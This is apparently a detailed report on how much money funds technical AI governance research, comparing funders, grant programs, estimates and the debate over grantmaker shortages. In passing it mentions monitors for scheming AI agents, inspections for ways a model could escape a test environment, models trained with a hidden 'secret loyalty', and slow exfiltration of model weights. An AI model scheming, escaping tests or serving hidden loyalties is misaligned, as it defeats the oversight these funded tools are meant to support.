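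If an inspector accepts approximate matches, a cheat could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya found that most of this variation isn't random. If the developer records the details of its setup, an inspector can reproduce the answers exactly, even on different hardware.

In another paper, Robi Rahman found that developers could get around rules based on the amount of computing used in training by spreading the work over many sites, each too small for regulators to track. Rahman estimated that less than $4 billion of hardware would be enough to pass 10^26 operations, the highest threshold in current regulation. Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari also built a classifier that uses a chip's power consumption and memory use to detect training without reading the data. Longview had asked for similar work in its 2025 call.

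ICML's workshop on technical AI governance is still small relative to the field. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, their proposal for the second one, Soder and Wei wrote that the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue". Other meetings have started to appear. ERA held a two-day conference in London in 2025, and a workshop on technologies for AI governance was scheduled for November 2026 in Hong Kong.

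### Why academics may struggle to use the money

**Length of grants.** A doctorate usually takes three to five years, but many of the grants described above last only one or two. Britain's systemic safety projects and the American AI Forge projects last 12 months. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered up to £3 million over 3 to 18 months, even for teams classed as "Research Centres". A professor who admits a doctoral student on an 18-month grant needs a renewal or other money before the student finishes. Short grants better suit postdoctoral researchers, whose contracts often last about two years.

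Oxford's program has done the most to solve this. AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* offered a place from October 2026 that covers all fees and a living allowance. TSG Lab, an Oxford research group, calls the program one of the few ways to get full funding there for a doctorate in this area, and especially recommends it to overseas students worried about fees. But Open Philanthropy's grant also lasts four years, so if it began in March 2025, it will end about a year and a half before a student who started in October 2026 completes the fourth year. Oxford may have set money aside for the gap, or the training centre may cover it, but new students will eventually need new funding.

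Universities add an overhead charge to research grants for buildings, administration and other shared costs. Schmidt Sciences limits this charge to 10%. If a project needs $1 million for salaries and equipment, a university that normally adds 50% would charge $500,000. Under the limit it can charge only $100,000 and has to find the other $400,000 elsewhere. Large universities can often cover this gap. Ohio State researchers have won several Schmidt Sciences awards, including one of $500,000 for AI safety. A smaller university may be less willing to accept the loss.

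AI Forge's first-round limit of $1.5 million included overheads, so their cost falls on the researchers rather than the university. At the same 50% rate, only $1 million would be left for research. None of the programs described here is known to have solved the problem of paying for overheads.

**Academic credit.** Computer science departments generally give more weight to papers at major conferences than to workshop papers or tools built for a regulator. Some workshops are also "non-archival", meaning they don't formally publish the papers they accept, as in Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* for a 2025 workshop on AI and regulation. Authors can submit the same work to a conference or journal, but reviewers there may see a useful auditing tool as too applied for computer science and too technical for public policy. Academic credit matters less to MIRI's staff, who don't depend on a university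 for promotion.

The Hong Kong workshop asked for two-page abstracts first, then full papers by 31 December, which reviewers would comment on, so it may give authors a more substantial publication. Oxford reduces the risk differently, because its students earn an ordinary doctorate from an engineering or computer science department, which other departments and employers will recognise even if they have never heard of technical AI governance.

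## How much money has gone to technical AI governance?

No funder publishes a total for technical AI governance, so any figure is an estimate. Programs wholly devoted to the field awarded about $9.5 million for 2024 and 2025. Adding a generous share of the funding from broader programs raises the total to about $280 million. Most of the difference depends on how much of Coefficient Giving's money is counted as technical AI governance funding.

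### What funders gave to AI safety as a whole

The best starting point is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of 13 funders updated on 1 November 2026. It covers all their giving on AI safety, of which technical AI governance is one part.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's guess from announced plans |
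| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in its hiring material |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools several donors' money | Not given | $100M | A target in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
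| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's guess |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | $0 | $11M | Ten months of grants, extended to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin | Not given | About $10M | Part of €50M pledged over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Ten months of grants, extended to a year |
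| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Manifund's estimate |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total, so an error in its row would affect that total more than a similar error in any other row.

Manifund got the $409 million figure from public lists of grants by two of Coefficient Giving's funds. One is for AI ($324 million) and the other is for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million), so some of the money may have gone to other subjects. The lists also leave out private grants, and the funder keeps revising them. The 2025 figure for the catastrophic risks fund fell by $12 million in two weeks.

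Coefficient Giving reports a lower total of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for its work on "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding." That description does not mention policy, which may explain part of the $58 million difference from Manifund's figure.

Forecasts are even less reliable. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion, and it had committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025.

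Longview's row shows the risk of extrapolating from half a year. The first version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the $177 million rise in the running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. That assumes the second half of the year will match the first, and it counts any unusually large early gift twice. The November version uses Longview's own target of $200 million instead, but Longview has since taken down the page that stated it.

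Some money also appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot now also makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, over a third of what Manifund expects to distribute all year. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall picture, and that seems right for the totals above.

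The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row is slightly too high because its $35 million includes grants outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the organisations the fund supported, puts AI's share at 86%, or about $30 million.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database that had tracked $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November. Users can break the funding down by subject, but Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the subject labels and may get them wrong. The database also contains guesses for funders that don't report their grants. These problems matter little for a total in the billions, but they could badly distort the total for a field as small as technical AI governance.

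### A ceiling for Coefficient Giving's governance grants

Coefficient Giving publishes a total for technical safety but not for governance. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million. The chief executive's letter gives the figure as $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

Subtracting $157 million from Manifund's $409 million leaves at most $252 million for governance and capacity building together in 2025, if both figures count the same grants. Using the funder's own total of $351 million instead, the maximum is $194 million.

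However, the figures probably do not count the same grants. According to the letter, the technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the two public lists contain only 232 grants for that year on all subjects. That would leave about 30 for everything else, including governance and capacity building, which is implausibly few for a funder with open calls in those two areas. The team's count may include private grants or grants listed under another year.

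Figures for 2024 differ similarly. An analysis of the public database, copied by Longterm Wiki, found $28 million in technical safety grants that year, about 60% of the $46 million in the letter.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving moved American AI policy from its governance team to a new public policy group, according to its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Comparisons between teams will be harder from 2026 because a fall in the governance team's total could just mean that another team had taken over some of its grants.

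### The estimate for 2024 and 2025

The next table covers 2024 and 2025, the two years for which Coefficient Giving's technical safety figures are available. It counts multi-year grants in full in the year they were awarded. Pounds are converted at $1.34, the rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, which the British government reports as £5.6 million and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports as $7.5 million. Canadian dollars are converted at 72 US cents. For Oxford's grant, the table uses the funder's conversion.

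| Class | Program | Total ($M) | Counted at most ($M) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | FlexHEG round | 4.1 | 4.1 | All |
| Dedicated | Oxford's doctoral program | 5.4 | 5.4 | All |
| Dedicated | Longview's hardware call | 2–10, planned | 10 | Longview awarded the maximum |
| Dedicated | Open Philanthropy's capability evaluations call | Unknown | – | Within the Coefficient Giving rows |
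| Listed | Open Philanthropy's governance call | Unknown | – | Within the next row |
| Listed and overlapping | Coefficient Giving's grants outside technical safety | 369 | 123 | One third |
| Overlapping | Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants | 203 | 49 | Evaluations in 2024; four of 21 research areas in 2025 |
| Overlapping | Other philanthropies' general giving | 210 | 21 | One tenth |
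| Overlapping | Schmidt Sciences' testing grants | 10 | 10 | All |
| Overlapping | AI Safety Fund | 10 | 9 | Same share as its later grants |
| Overlapping | NIST's center at Carnegie Mellon | 6 | 6 | All |
| Overlapping | NIST's two MITRE centers | 20 | 10 | Half |
| Overlapping | UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | 5.4 | 2.9 | Clear and borderline projects |
| Overlapping | UK Challenge Fund | 6.7, planned | 3.4 | Half |
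| Overlapping | UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund | 14.7, planned | 14.7 | All |
| Overlapping | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 79, planned | 7.9 | One tenth |
| Overlapping | Canada's research program, to March 2026 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Clear and borderline projects |
| | **Total** | | **278** | |

The FlexHEG round and the Oxford program awarded $9.5 million, which is a lower bound on the total. The true total is higher, because this figure excludes other grants that clearly fit the definition, such as the $6 million for Carnegie Mellon's measurement center. It also excludes two dedicated programs whose awards are not public.

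The largest part of the upper estimate is a third of Coefficient Giving's grants outside technical safety. Those grants totaled $369 million over both years, excluding the Oxford grant. A third is generous because technical AI governance was one of six subjects in the governance call, so an equal split would give it a sixth, and much of the capacity-building money paid for general training.

A third is a more reasonable share to count for some policy organisations. According to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $11.5 million over two years to a think tank that works on AI policy and standards, compute governance, and international governance. If a third went to compute governance, that would be about $3.8 million.

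For technical safety, the 2024 part of the estimate is $19 million, which is the 68% of $28 million in funding classed as evaluations or benchmarking in the database analysis copied by Longterm Wiki. The 2025 part is $30 million, based on the four areas of the technical safety call that fit the definition at least on a broad reading, and on the assumption that all 21 areas received equal amounts.

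The row for other philanthropies combines the general giving of Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Several have no usable 2024 figure. The one-tenth share comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose FlexHEG round was about a tenth of its $41 million total that year.

### How much do the assumptions matter?

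Changing one assumption at a time moves the upper estimate as follows.

| Changed assumption | Upper estimate |
|---|---|
| Half of Coefficient Giving's grants outside technical safety count | $339M |
| A sixth of them count | $216M |
| A tenth of them count | $192M |
| Coefficient Giving's own 2025 total replaces the public lists | $259M |
| Evaluations took 68% of its technical safety money in 2025 too | $355M |
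| Only the two clearest of the 21 safety areas count | $263M |
| Planned budgets do not count | $242M |

The 68% share probably did not hold in 2025. The benchmarks round of late 2023 may have inflated the 2024 share, and the 2025 safety call covered a much wider range of subjects. Coefficient Giving could improve the estimate most by publishing how much it awarded through the governance and evaluations calls, which would replace the estimate's weakest assumption.

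A more cautious estimate would count a tenth of the grants outside technical safety, only the two clearest safety areas, and no planned budgets. This reduces the two-year total to about $141 million, or roughly $70 million a year. That figure is more plausible than either bound, but it still depends on the survey's broad definition. Roughly $50 million of it paid for testing and measuring models, and classing that work as safety research instead would bring the total closer to $90 million.

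### What 2026 adds

Even if a quarter of Epoch AI's $68 million grant goes to economics and other non-technical work, the remaining $51 million is over five times the dedicated awards of the previous two years. If technical AI governance receives a tenth of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion, the total would be $100 million, and Epoch's $51 million would be about half of it.

Other new money is still in the planning stage. The GTR AI Safety Fund lists international agreements and verification as one of its six areas of interest, so it belongs in the listed class. If the fund split its expected $10 million a year equally, that area would get about $1.7 million, some of it for diplomacy and law.

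The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Before a model's release, the inspectors would look for security problems such as leaks or ways for the model to escape a test environment. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders contribute twice as much. The prize is for inspections, so it would count as research funding only to the extent that winners develop new methods.

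### Compared with alignment research

In July 2026 the non-profit Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which describes it as its largest for AI safety. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and computing needs. The full grant exceeds the cautious estimate for all technical AI governance in 2024 and 2025, and the base alone is 11 times the total of the dedicated awards.

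Resolution wants to partly automate alignment research, using AI models to help with theory and running small and medium-sized experiments. It does not plan any large training runs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to make grants, so adding those grants to the total would count the same money twice. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation.

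The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million (about $36 million) in funding, nearly four times as much as the dedicated awards for technical AI governance.

Comparisons of governance funding with other funding can be misleading when they use recipients' announcements. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Its supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, whose own totals already include much of this money. FAR.AI also does evaluations, so part of its funding counts as governance funding.

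These sums are weak evidence of how much funders value each subject, partly because alignment research can be expensive. Resolution, for example, needs a great deal of computing and offers salaries "well above nonprofit and academic norms" because it competes with AI companies for staff. Coefficient Giving could have made 800 grants the size of its AI Standards Lab grant with the same $160 million, but there may not be 800 teams able to do useful work on standards. Grant totals also leave out work that governments do with their own staff.

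A single grant can also change the comparison. Without the Resolution grant, the two largest AI grants that Coefficient Giving described in September 2026 would be Redwood's and Epoch's, which are almost equal in size.

By its own figures, Coefficient Giving's AI funding grew by $183 million between 2024 and 2025, and $111 million of that increase (61%) went to technical safety. Technical safety funding more than tripled, while the rest of its AI funding grew by about 60%. In a letter, the chief executive attributes the growth partly to better AI models, which had made safety experiments more practical, and partly to a detailed call for proposals. The funder may therefore have been responding to better opportunities in technical safety rather than deciding that governance mattered less.

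## Which gaps have funders named, and is money what is missing?

Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the British government have named tools that AI governance needs but nobody has finished building. By December 2026, funded projects covered parts of many of these gaps, but none had clearly closed one. Coefficient Giving says the main shortages are of good applications and of grantmakers, the staff who find, assess and shape grants. Critics say it could give well-known organisations much more money straight away. Figures from open calls partly support both sides.

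### The missing tools

When Coefficient Giving advertised in late 2025 for staff who would find founders, it gave seven examples of gaps. Four fit the survey's definition of technical AI governance: verifying international AI agreements, protecting models from theft, monitoring dangerous AI behaviour in the wild, and reporting incidents. The other three were policy work in neglected countries, better written specifications of how models should behave, and ways for companies or countries to calm a crisis.

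The funder wanted two kinds of software to protect model weights from theft. One would let a developer do nearly all its work on a leading model inside confidential computing, the kind of protected hardware that Imperial's C3Infer project uses. The protection has to cover nearly all the work because a thief can copy the weights at any stage where they are exposed, such as testing.

The other was router software to detect and block model weights leaving a company's network. A speed limit alone would not be enough, because a thief copying 500 gigabytes of weights at 0.1 megabytes per second would finish in about 58 days, and such a slow leak is easy to hide among a model's ordinary answers. The software would have to add up small transfers over weeks and recognise the ones that are not legitimate.

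In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's AI governance and policy team, again named verification as a gap. He also wanted more specialised third-party auditors, a credible scorecard of AI companies, and better ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He thought the field needed dozens of new projects.

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy asked for hardware proposals on location checks, tamper-resistant enclosures and limits on how fast data can leave a machine. Its 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July, covered ways to stop a small group from using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. One danger is a "secret loyalty", where someone trains a model to serve their own interests without its other users noticing.

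Longview suggested hashing a model's weights and checking the result against an independent registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code. An official could then confirm that the model running in a ministry is the one that auditors examined. Hashing would not reveal a secret loyalty that the auditors had missed, so auditable training records, which Longview also wanted, would help. Longview warned applicants that a state could misuse such tools to control who trains models.

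The British government named some of the same gaps on 29 January 2026, when it asked companies and researchers how to protect the computing systems behind advanced AI. Its *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists eight possible research areas, including confidential computing suited to AI, proof that a system is running exactly the approved weights, and ways to detect data theft across the fast connections between chips. The government said the request was not a funding competition. It planned to use the answers to choose research priorities and design pilots.

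In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described a broader gap. It said that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing advanced systems, and that risks now appear while a model is still in development. The Institute wants to work with developers on better practices, which could later become formal standards.

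Some funders think the most important gap lies outside technical work. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, says the field has built real capacity but lacks the political and organisational infrastructure to protect and use it. One of its examples is a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that is expanding its polling and press work to defend the UK's position on AI safety.

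### What had funders paid for by December 2026?

The table compares the technical gaps with publicly known grants and projects.

| Gap | Who named it, and when | Work by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying international AI agreements | Coefficient Giving, late 2025 and May 2026 | Partial: FlexHEG components and research on treaty checks |
| Confidential computing for the whole development process | Coefficient Giving, late 2025; the British government named related research in January 2026 | Partial: Imperial's C3Infer covers the use of a finished model |
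| Detecting the theft of model weights | Coefficient Giving, late 2025; British government, January 2026 | No known funded tool |
| Monitoring dangerous behaviour in the wild | Coefficient Giving, late 2025 | Partial: Apollo Research's monitors for scheming agents |
| Incident reporting | Coefficient Giving, late 2025 | Partial: a study of investigations at Nottingham and a database of security incidents |
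| More specialised third-party auditors | Coefficient Giving, May 2026 | Partial: funded evaluators such as METR and Apollo exist, but the funder wants more |
| Chip location checks | Longview, 2025 | Nvidia has its own tool; Longview's grants are not public |
| Tamper-resistant enclosures | Longview, 2025 | Partial: TamperSec has funding but no published test by expert attackers |
| Weight registries and auditable training records | Longview, 2026 | No known funded project |

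Much of this work, including the FlexHEG round and the British systemic grants, began before Coefficient Giving published its lists, so the funder probably knew about it and still considered the gaps open. This is reasonable, since C3Infer, for example, covers only one stage of a model's lifecycle.

Other projects may exist, since Longview Philanthropy has not named the recipients of either call and Coefficient Giving makes some grants privately. Three of the ten people listed on Longview's AI grantmaking team specialise in technical AI governance, compute verification or AI security, so Longview is probably still funding such work. Coefficient Giving has also worked with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent security problems. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker commented on Muehlhauser's post that Heron had started programs to address them.

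### Why Coefficient Giving wants more grantmakers

Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers could find and check suitable projects. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

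Muehlhauser divided the funder's work into three kinds: assessing proposals, renewing and expanding earlier grants, and creating new projects through active grantmaking, which needs the most staff time per dollar. Founders are scarce too, but he argued that a larger grantmaking staff could spend more time looking for them.

The $30 million figure is plausible as an average. One commenter estimated that the field had about 50 full-time grantmakers, though probably somewhat more. Dividing Manifund's forecast of $1.85 billion in AI safety giving for 2026 by 50 gives $37 million each. But an average does not show how much one more grantmaker would add, because a new hire may take over grants that a colleague would have made anyway. The amount of money left unspent for lack of staff would be better evidence, but Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published it.

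Other funders report the same problem, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In one example, Coefficient Giving gave seed funding to two researchers leaving a major AI laboratory. Catherine Brewer, who works for the funder, said the grant probably would not have happened if staff had been slower, because both researchers had other offers. Coefficient Giving is the charity's main funder and used to employ the guide's author, so the guide is not independent evidence.

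Coefficient Giving also argued, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, that total funding was still too low, and it invited new donors to enter the field. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main source of money, is not well placed to support some organisations, and others want to avoid depending on one donor. Those organisations can be short of money even while Good Ventures has more than its advisers can spend well.

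### Could known organisations use the money now?

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in a comment on 17 May 2026 that he could immediately name five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use by Coefficient Giving's own standards: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered the list as an illustration, not a considered recommendation. Those grants would require no search for recipients and would total $50 million, more than Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new grantmaker's whole first year.

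Alexander also made an argument about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him. They spend a month or two investigating and then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is too hard to do well this way, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient Giving was desperate for grantmakers and these organisations still needed money.

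Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five organisations individually but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet the funder's standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
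- It is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to investigate soon.

He added that Alexander might not have heard about a large grant the funder had just approved. Another commenter pointed out that almost all of the five organisations had received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the previous year.

Muehlhauser said he did not know many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest recipients. Many others were existing Coefficient Giving grantees, and he guessed that the same four reasons explained a lot of those cases. In some cases he had specific information that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and background would have made the same choice. He said that, at least on his team, most of the new staff's time would probably go to strategy and active grantmaking. As far as he knew, nearly all of the fund's grants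 were responses to applications, which take much less time.

Alexander had also asked why the funder could not hire some of the many bright young people who want such work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker had earlier told him that the shortage was of relatively senior people. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, saying that several of his staff had joined straight from university, or during or soon after graduate school, and had directed large sums within 18 months. But he said the funder could hire only so many beginners before it needed more managers.

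The reply answers the objection well for new tools, because temporary evaluators can choose between applications but cannot fund router software to prevent the theft of model weights if nobody has proposed to write it. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's FlexHEG round shows that a funder can specify a missing tool and invite people to build it without personally recruiting a founder.

The reply is weaker for established organisations. Two of Muehlhauser's four reasons are delays caused by a lack of staff time, which temporary evaluators could probably shorten. As an easy improvement, a commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. Organisations that were only waiting in a queue could then get money sooner, and the fund could look more closely at those that had failed to meet Coefficient Giving's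 standard.

Another commenter doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. Extrapolating from older figures, the commenter estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety, or 28 for each of the 50 grantmakers. At about ten people per organisation, that is only about three organisations per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who would join the field if someone funded them. The commenter was unconvinced and argued that if good projects are scarce, some grantmakers should leave and start projects themselves.

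Coefficient Giving has a similar problem hiring grantmakers. It extended the deadline for the jobs because it had too few applications, but it eventually received over 1,500, according to a rejection email that a commenter later posted. Muehlhauser said the funder often ended hiring rounds without enough people who met its standard. Critics replied that hiring a slightly weaker grantmaker would be better than leaving millions of dollars unspent. The shortage is therefore partly a result of the standard the funder chose, though a poor grantmaker could waste money or support something harmful.

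The case for more grantmakers depends heavily on how well active grantmaking works. One commenter wanted much more evidence before accepting it, because helping others start new work is usually hard. Muehlhauser wrote that much of the funder's success came from finding people outside its usual networks who then built large new organisations, but he did not name them.

### What do success rates in open calls show?

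Three calls described in earlier sections have enough published figures to compare. The figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* and its announcement of alignment grants, and from the Frontier Model Forum's announcement of AI Safety Fund grants.

| Call | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Share of applications | Share of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
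| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Under 7% | 24% |
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | Under 8% | 59% |
| AI Safety Fund, open calls | Over 100 | Not public | 11 | Under 11% | Not public |

All three success rates are low, but a low rate can result from too little money or too few good proposals. Suppose two funders each receive 100 proposals and fund ten, a success rate of 10%. Funder A has 40 good proposals but money for only ten. Funder B has money for 40 grants but finds only ten good proposals. More money would help Funder A immediately, while Funder B needs better proposals or a lower standard. A third funder might have the same rate because it has enough money and good proposals but too few staff to investigate them.

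In the systemic scheme, the budget largely determined the success rate. When the UK government opened the call, it said it would support around 20 projects with £4 million, so 100 applications would have meant a success rate of about 20%, and 1,000 would have meant about 2%. The 62 shortlisted proposals that got no grant may include good ones that the budget could not cover, but some may have been too weak, and nobody has published their scores.

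The Alignment Project provides better evidence that money was a constraint. Its later total of £27 million supported 60 projects, with an average grant of about £450,000. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects of that size. OpenAI said its contribution would affect only how many vetted teams could get support, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This suggests that fundable proposals lacked money, unless the Institute used some of the extra money to make larger grants.

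Staff time mattered there as well. The Institute's team helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before the final review, and 60 of them succeeded. That rate must be high partly because the weakest applications were rejected first, but the help may also have contributed. If it did, more staff could have made more of the other 700 applications fundable, which is similar to Muehlhauser's argument.

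The AI Safety Fund looks more like Funder B. It turned down about 90 proposals and still has money left, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If money had been the only limit, the fund could have supported a few more applicants, though it may have kept a reserve while it changed managers.

None of these rates applies specifically to technical AI governance. The Alignment Project is mostly for alignment research, and only four of the 20 systemic grants clearly fit the survey's definition. The rates also treat each call separately, so if a team applies to five funders and one accepts, the other four record a rejection even though the project is funded.

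Funders could settle much of the dispute by publishing a few more figures for each call:

- how many rejected proposals reviewers considered good enough to fund
- how much of the budget was left at the end
- how many applications each subject attracted
- how many proposals staff rejected or delayed because they had no time to investigate
- how many rejected teams found money elsewhere, and what they achieved

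The number of good proposals left unfunded is the most useful of these figures. If it is high and the budget is spent, money is the main problem, but if it is low and money remains, the problem is too few good proposals. Counting applications by subject would show gaps that a single overall rate hides. For example, a funder could receive 50 plans for new tests of AI models and none for detecting theft of model weights.

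Such figures would also test whether funders receive plenty of good proposals for familiar kinds of work but few for the tools they most want, which is the most likely explanation of the record as a whole.

### Who pays for projects under $200,000 a year?

In its governance call, Open Philanthropy preferred to leave projects below $200,000 a year to other funders, probably to save staff time. A grantmaker giving out $30 million a year in $100,000 grants would have to make 300 grants, or about six a week. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post added that legal risk and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals or across borders bring extra costs.

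The preference was not a strict rule. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant fMMStl4R8m*, Open Philanthropy recommended $264,666 over two years, about $132,000 a year, in November 2024 for an Oxford project on protecting advanced AI from cyber theft. Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin lead the project at the university's school of government. The record does not show whether the money came through the governance call.

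Several other funders have made small grants.

| Funder or program | Size of grant | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 | Closed |
| UK Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Closed |
| Foresight Institute's security program | $10,000 to just over $300,000 | Reduced to a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 before the change of name | In transition |
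| Manifund | About $26,000 on average in 2025 | Taking applications in mid-2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | Small, fast grants to individuals and new projects | Started making grants in 2026 |

The British programs and Foresight Institute's call were the closest to technical AI governance, but all have closed or narrowed. The other three funders support AI safety in general. Manifund expected them to give a combined $23 million or so in 2026. If a tenth of that went to technical AI governance, it would pay for about 23 projects of $100,000 each, across every subject in the survey.

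Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call for proposals partly filled the gap while the call was open. Longview expected typical grants to start at $100,000 a year and offered separate career funding for training, independent study or a break from teaching. But every proposal had to address extreme concentration of power, so a small study of chip smuggling would probably not have qualified.

Small grants suit some gaps much better than others. A researcher can test an auditing method, study incident reports or write a first version of a monitoring tool for less than $200,000. A hardware prototype usually costs more, and the FlexHEG grants to engineering firms were each more than $400,000. A small study can still show whether an idea deserves a larger grant, and it gives a new researcher the track record that larger funders want.

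One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving start its own program of very small grants, run by less experienced people. Those who chose grants well could gradually take charge of larger budgets. This would support small projects and train grantmakers. But experienced staff would have to supervise the beginners, and Muehlhauser says managers' time is already scarce.
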